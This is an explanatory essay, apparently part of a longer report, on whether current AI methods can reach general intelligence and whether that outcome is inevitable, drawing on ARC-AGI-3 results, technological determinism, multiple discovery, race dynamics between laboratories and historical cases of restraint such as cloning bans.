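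ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, where OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard setup. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the second setup seems a reasonable comparison with people, although ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the first.

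With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. The model worked out the rules of a game and wrote them down in its own compact notation, which looks much like the causal model-building that critics had said was missing.

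The record refutes the claim that systems descended from language models cannot solve new puzzles or learn the rules of an unfamiliar world by exploring it. It does not establish general intelligence, and ARC Prize said from the start that a perfect score would not prove it. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Companies also had good reason to train their systems on similar puzzles once the benchmark became famous, and this training may have raised scores more than it raised general ability.

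### The same hill or a new one

Both sides can cite this record as support. Chollet had said that making models bigger would not be enough, and GPT-4.5's results supported this. According to The Decoder's summary, he attributes the renewed progress in 2024 to *test-time adaptation*, in which a system adapts itself to a new problem while working on it. On this reading, the field left a local optimum and began improving by a different method. Results from small systems also support this reading. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in that year's competition with programs that run offline, and credits symbolic reasoning as well as test-time adaptation. The best score was 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier.

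Defenders of current methods can reply that the leading models are still transformers trained first on human text, and that reinforcement learning is decades older than transformers. Companies built the new systems by training the old ones further. Without the language model, reinforcement learning would have had few correct attempts to reward.

Applying the three parts of the definition narrows the disagreement. The starting position was the same, since reasoning models begin as ordinary language models. The score changed from predicting the next word to getting the answer right. The permitted moves also changed, because a model could now write thousands of words of working and learn from its own attempts. Even if language models trained only to predict text were at a local optimum in 2024, a new move provided a way off it, as flipping every bit does in the trap. Researchers did not have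 to go back and start again, as "dead end" and "off-ramp" had suggested they would.

How much reinforcement learning added is still partly open. If it only brought out solutions that a model could already find, as in Yue's experiments, the underlying language model would still limit performance. Liu's longer training runs and the later ARC-AGI-3 scores make that less likely, although the systems that produced those scores had also changed in many other ways.

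A prediction about "current methods" can be tested only if its author defines the term beforehand. AI Impacts defines them as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas", but reasonable people disagree about whether reinforcement learning on chains of thought was such an idea. Critics who say current methods are stuck can never be proved wrong if they count every success as a new method. Defenders may be tempted to count any system that uses a neural network as the method they originally backed.

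The change has weakened Sutton's objection least, because most of these systems still do not update their weights as they work. GPT-6 Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, and everything it learned about a game was in its notes and its preserved reasoning. That was enough for games that took people about ten minutes each. Learning a profession takes a person years, and it is not yet clear whether notes can replace weight updates over that long a period.

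## Whether progress towards general intelligence is inevitable

Critics who call current methods a dead end expect AI research to fall short of general intelligence. Others call general intelligence inevitable, which is a much stronger claim than saying that machines could have it, or even that they probably will.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | No law of nature or logic forbids it | A proof that covers every artificial system |
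| Feasible | People could build it with time and resources they can realistically get | A proof that every practical route fails |
| Likely | It will probably happen, given what people will actually do | Good evidence that the work will fail or stop |
| Inevitable | It will happen whatever people realistically choose to do | One realistic course of events without it |

Each claim can be true while the one below it is false. No law of physics forbids finding a 300-bit cipher key by trying every possibility, but doing so within a year would take about 6 × 10^82 operations a second, hundreds of times the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) mentions a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which is feasible but unlikely. A candidate with a 90% chance of winning an election can still lose.

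### What a claim of inevitability has to prove

Van Rooij and colleagues treat building human-like AI as a search through a space of possible systems. They argue that anyone who calls success inevitable in practice must meet a high standard by having a tractable procedure that provably finds such a system if one exists. They think the Ingenia theorem rules out any such procedure, so they conclude that the claim of inevitability is a logical contradiction.

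The standard is too strict, even if one ignores the problems with the theorem. A newspaper editor can be practically certain from experience that some readers will finish tomorrow's crossword, although nobody has a procedure that provably solves every crossword. Companies have likewise planned production with the simplex method since the early 1950s. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty proved that this method can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, but companies kept using it because it was fast on the problems they had.

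Experience gives less reason for confidence about something nobody has built before. Van Rooij and colleagues recall that in 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Nearly 70 years later, people still disagree about when that will happen. So van Rooij and colleagues are right that success isn't guaranteed. But the search may still succeed, and their argument doesn't contradict an engineer who gives it an 80% chance.

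Publicity for the paper blurred the difference between "infeasible" and "impossible". ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible* quotes van Rooij calling artificial general intelligence "impossible" and its pursuit "a fool's errand". The paper itself allows that human-like AI may be possible in principle.

Most people who call general intelligence inevitable mean that it would bring so much money and power that somebody will keep trying until it works. They don't claim to have an algorithm that is guaranteed to produce it. Their view assumes both that enough effort would succeed and that the effort will continue. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have studied both assumptions for other technologies.

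### Technological determinism

*Technological determinism* is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) defends a moderate version. He believed that production technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, so that no society could develop the steam mill before the hand mill, or nuclear power before it had mastered electricity.

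Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Technology rarely leaps ahead. For example, nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700. And many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years, although their willingness doesn't show that they would be right.

His explanation was that each step needs both knowledge and industrial skill. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam machine in antiquity, but a useful steam engine also requires large, accurate iron cylinders. In the 18th century, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Neural networks fit this pattern, since they weren't practical until suitable chips were available.

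But even if technologies can only be developed in a fixed order, the next one may never be developed. A society with electricity may never build a nuclear reactor, even if nuclear power requires electricity. Heilbroner limited his claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and he thought that incentives affect its direction. France and England each introduced interchangeable parts, but the idea did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner expected technology to keep seeming like an outside force until the public had far more control over it.

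In 1990, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three meanings of technological determinism. On the *normative* account, a society lets efficiency and productivity override its other values. On the *unintended consequences* account, technology has effects that nobody foresaw. On the *nomological* account, the laws of nature and the existing state of technology fix what happens next, whatever people want. Bimber argued that only the nomological account is both technological and deterministic. Few historians defend it, but it is the only one of the three that would make general intelligence inevitable, because a society can change its values, and people can sometimes avoid an outcome once they see it coming.

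Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks scholars dismissed determinism too quickly. In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described several milder versions, including two that begin with somebody's choice. In *technological politics*, people build their aims into a design, as with the straight boulevards of Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots. In *technological momentum*, a system becomes hard to abandon once people have built it, as with cities designed around cars. This resembles the lock-in that may keep AI research on its present methods.

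Dafoe also thinks the answer depends on scale. Historians who study an invention closely find competing visions and dead ends, and for years nobody knew what shape the bicycle would take. But over decades, some trends seem to continue whatever any one person decides, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

*Technological inevitability* (2008) collects evidence for the close-up view. Thomas Hughes's history of electric power shows that engineers could turn the same scientific discoveries into many different machines. In Chicago's grain trade, other institutions could have worked about as well as the grain elevator and the futures market. These examples show that people could have chosen other forms of a technology, but they are weaker evidence that people could have done without the capability, since cities organised their power supplies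 differently but all ended up with electricity. Similarly, people's choices might determine who controls general intelligence and what form it takes, but not whether anyone builds it.

### Simultaneous invention

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in which scientists independently made similar discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes thousands of such cases on record. Merton concluded that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators pay attention to the problem.

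*Classics in Historiography of Science* reports that Merton suggested every discovery is in principle a multiple one, even if only one person seems to have made it. For example, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists made them again. In Merton's view, a genius can do the work of many lesser scientists and so speed up discovery, but is not indispensable.

AI research has its own examples. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If Merton was right, one company or scientist cannot prevent general intelligence just by refusing to work on it.

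This evidence is limited because it comes only from discoveries that somebody made. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 184 apples are chosen by exactly two men, 61 by exactly three, and 368 by nobody. The figures for two and three are close to those for 264 multiple discoveries Merton had collected, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Scientists could therefore make many multiple discoveries and still miss more than a third of what they could have found, at least until someone tries again.

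A useful technology can also go undeveloped for years for lack of attention. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939. No one had banned penicillin or proved that it was too hard to make, and bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

Merton's conclusion applies to general intelligence only if both of his conditions hold. The necessary knowledge might never accumulate if the problem is too hard, and governments or companies could direct attention elsewhere.

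### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a broader principle, the *technological completion conjecture*. According to this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology seldom keeps it out of reach forever. Better instruments and understanding can eventually make it so easy to develop that even a tiny effort succeeds, or people may get the same capability in another way. Heilbroner quotes a 1952 count of 21 basically different means of flying. If there are also many routes to general intelligence, closing one may only delay it.

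The conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues, as would happen under a permanent ban on advanced AI. The conjecture's condition would still hold under such a ban, because it concerns research in general, and a civilisation could stop working on AI while continuing with medicine and physics.

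Obtaining a capability also does not mean using it. Bostrom says one can deny that history had to take the course it did. If history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time or not at all.

The conjecture sets no deadline. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom asks people who doubt that advanced technologies will ever arrive whether they doubt that the technologies are feasible or only doubt the timescale. Someone who thinks a technology will not arrive in 50 years may think differently about 10,000 years. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that human-like AI will arrive in the next few decades, and Bostrom's conjecture could be true even if they are right. The conjecture also gives little support to a company's forecast of general intelligence by 2030.

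### Competition between firms and states

Research might continue because anyone who stopped would be vulnerable to competitors who didn't. In his shorter essay, Bostrom observes that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He made an exception for a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, because it would have no outside competitor.

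Dafoe made this argument in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door with "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Japan, for example, industrialised within a few decades of American steamships forcing it to open its ports in the 1850s.

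How strong this pressure is depends on what each competitor expects to gain. Suppose that two AI laboratories each choose whether to race towards general intelligence or pause, and that one of them values the outcomes as follows:

| The laboratory's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

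Now suppose that racing creates a danger that takes 3 points from each laboratory, whether one or both race. If its rival pauses, a laboratory gets 3 by pausing and only 1 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −2 by pausing and −1 by racing. Racing is now the better choice only for a laboratory that expects its rival to race. An agreement to pause could therefore hold if both laboratories believed in the danger and trusted each other to keep the agreement.

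In a game like this, the belief that general intelligence is inevitable can help bring it about, since a laboratory that is sure others will race has a reason to race too. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic choice. Dafoe acknowledged this criticism but warned against giving people who want to shape history a naive picture of what they can change. He thinks they should avoid spending effort where competition will cancel it out. Both points can be right, because the pressure to race is real but depends partly on what competitors believe.

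### Cases of restraint

Grace, who co-founded AI Impacts, argues that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many assume. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering and genetic modification of humans. In one case, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She thinks it is a mistake to treat every obstacle as either permanent or useless, since a temporary delay can matter.

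**Human cloning.** In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Scientists kept cloning animals, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person. These bans have been easy to keep partly because cloning fails so often and few people want a clone. Countries have enforced similar limits on editing human embryos. A Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

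**Supersonic passenger flight.** Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The British and French airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it used a lot of fuel, and only 14 entered airline service. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban. People gave up supersonic travel for decades even though they knew how to do it, but high costs were as much a reason as any decision about noise, and the technology may return.

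The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A 1995 agreement banned lasers designed to blind people. Armies had not yet deployed them widely, and the ban has mostly held. Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, limiting how many countries have a weapon is different from preventing its invention, and general intelligence would exist as soon as one developer built it.

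One objection is that these are weak parallels to general intelligence. Human cloning offers little profit or military advantage, Concorde was expensive to run, and Grace concedes that biological weapons may not be useful. General intelligence would be valuable in almost every industry and in war. Developers can also sell each improvement along the way, whereas a partly successful attempt to clone a person has no commercial value.

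AI development could also be easier to restrain because training the most advanced models requires huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a laboratory for growing germs, and chips that only a few companies can make. This advantage would shrink if developers learned to train equally capable models with much less computing power.

The historical parallels don't have to be close to count against a claim of inevitability. One realistic course of events without general intelligence would refute the claim, and the historical cases make such a course more credible, though they don't show that it is likely. Cases where restraint was only temporary count more against "inevitable by 2030" than against "inevitable eventually".

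### Difficulty and decision

General intelligence may never arrive because nobody can build it, or because the people who could build it choose not to. Governments have funded research on fusion power since the 1950s, and there is still no commercial fusion power station, although nobody has forbidden one. By contrast, the US government chose to stop funding its supersonic airliner in 1971, when it could have continued.

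A theorem about learning is relevant only to how hard general intelligence is to build. A proof that every practical route fails would show that general intelligence is not inevitable, however much companies and governments wanted it. But a theorem about examples or computing time cannot be used to predict whether a parliament will ban a technology or investors will stop funding it. The failure of the Ingenia theorem therefore removes an argument that general intelligence is too hard to build, but does not make it inevitable. Nor would a ban that lasted a century show that general intelligence was hard to learn.

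Difficulty can still influence decisions by raising costs. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, after spending about $2 billion on it. Physicists knew how to build the machine, but its estimated cost had more than doubled. AI companies could face a similar decision if each step towards general intelligence became much more expensive and brought in too little revenue.

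### Forecasts and proposed bans in late 2026

Leading researchers now give early dates for general intelligence. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reports that Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg puts the chance of "minimal AGI" by then at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Both men co-founded DeepMind, so they know the work well but may also be inclined to expect it to succeed.

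These forecasts don't claim that AGI is inevitable. Legg's estimate leaves a 35% chance that minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028. A forecast of this kind also depends on both how hard the problem is and whether people decide to keep working on it. If there is a 90% chance that the work continues without a halt, a 65% forecast implies that continued work has about a 72% chance of succeeding in time. Someone who agreed about the difficulty but saw only a 60% chance that the work would continue should forecast about 43%.

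Some politicians want to make a halt more likely. In October 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders released a video called "AI could wipe out the working class", which Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses in connection with technological determinism. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). It would also pause advanced AI development, so it could stop American work on general intelligence too.

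The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Even the full bill would not bind laboratories in other countries, and people who think competition makes general intelligence inevitable would expect those laboratories to continue. The bill's supporters would need an international agreement or some other reason for rivals to stop.

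Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back.

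The staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Internal use would not stop progress towards general intelligence either, because a company can keep improving a model that only its staff use. Ending training would stop that company's progress, but its rivals would have to decide whether to do the same.
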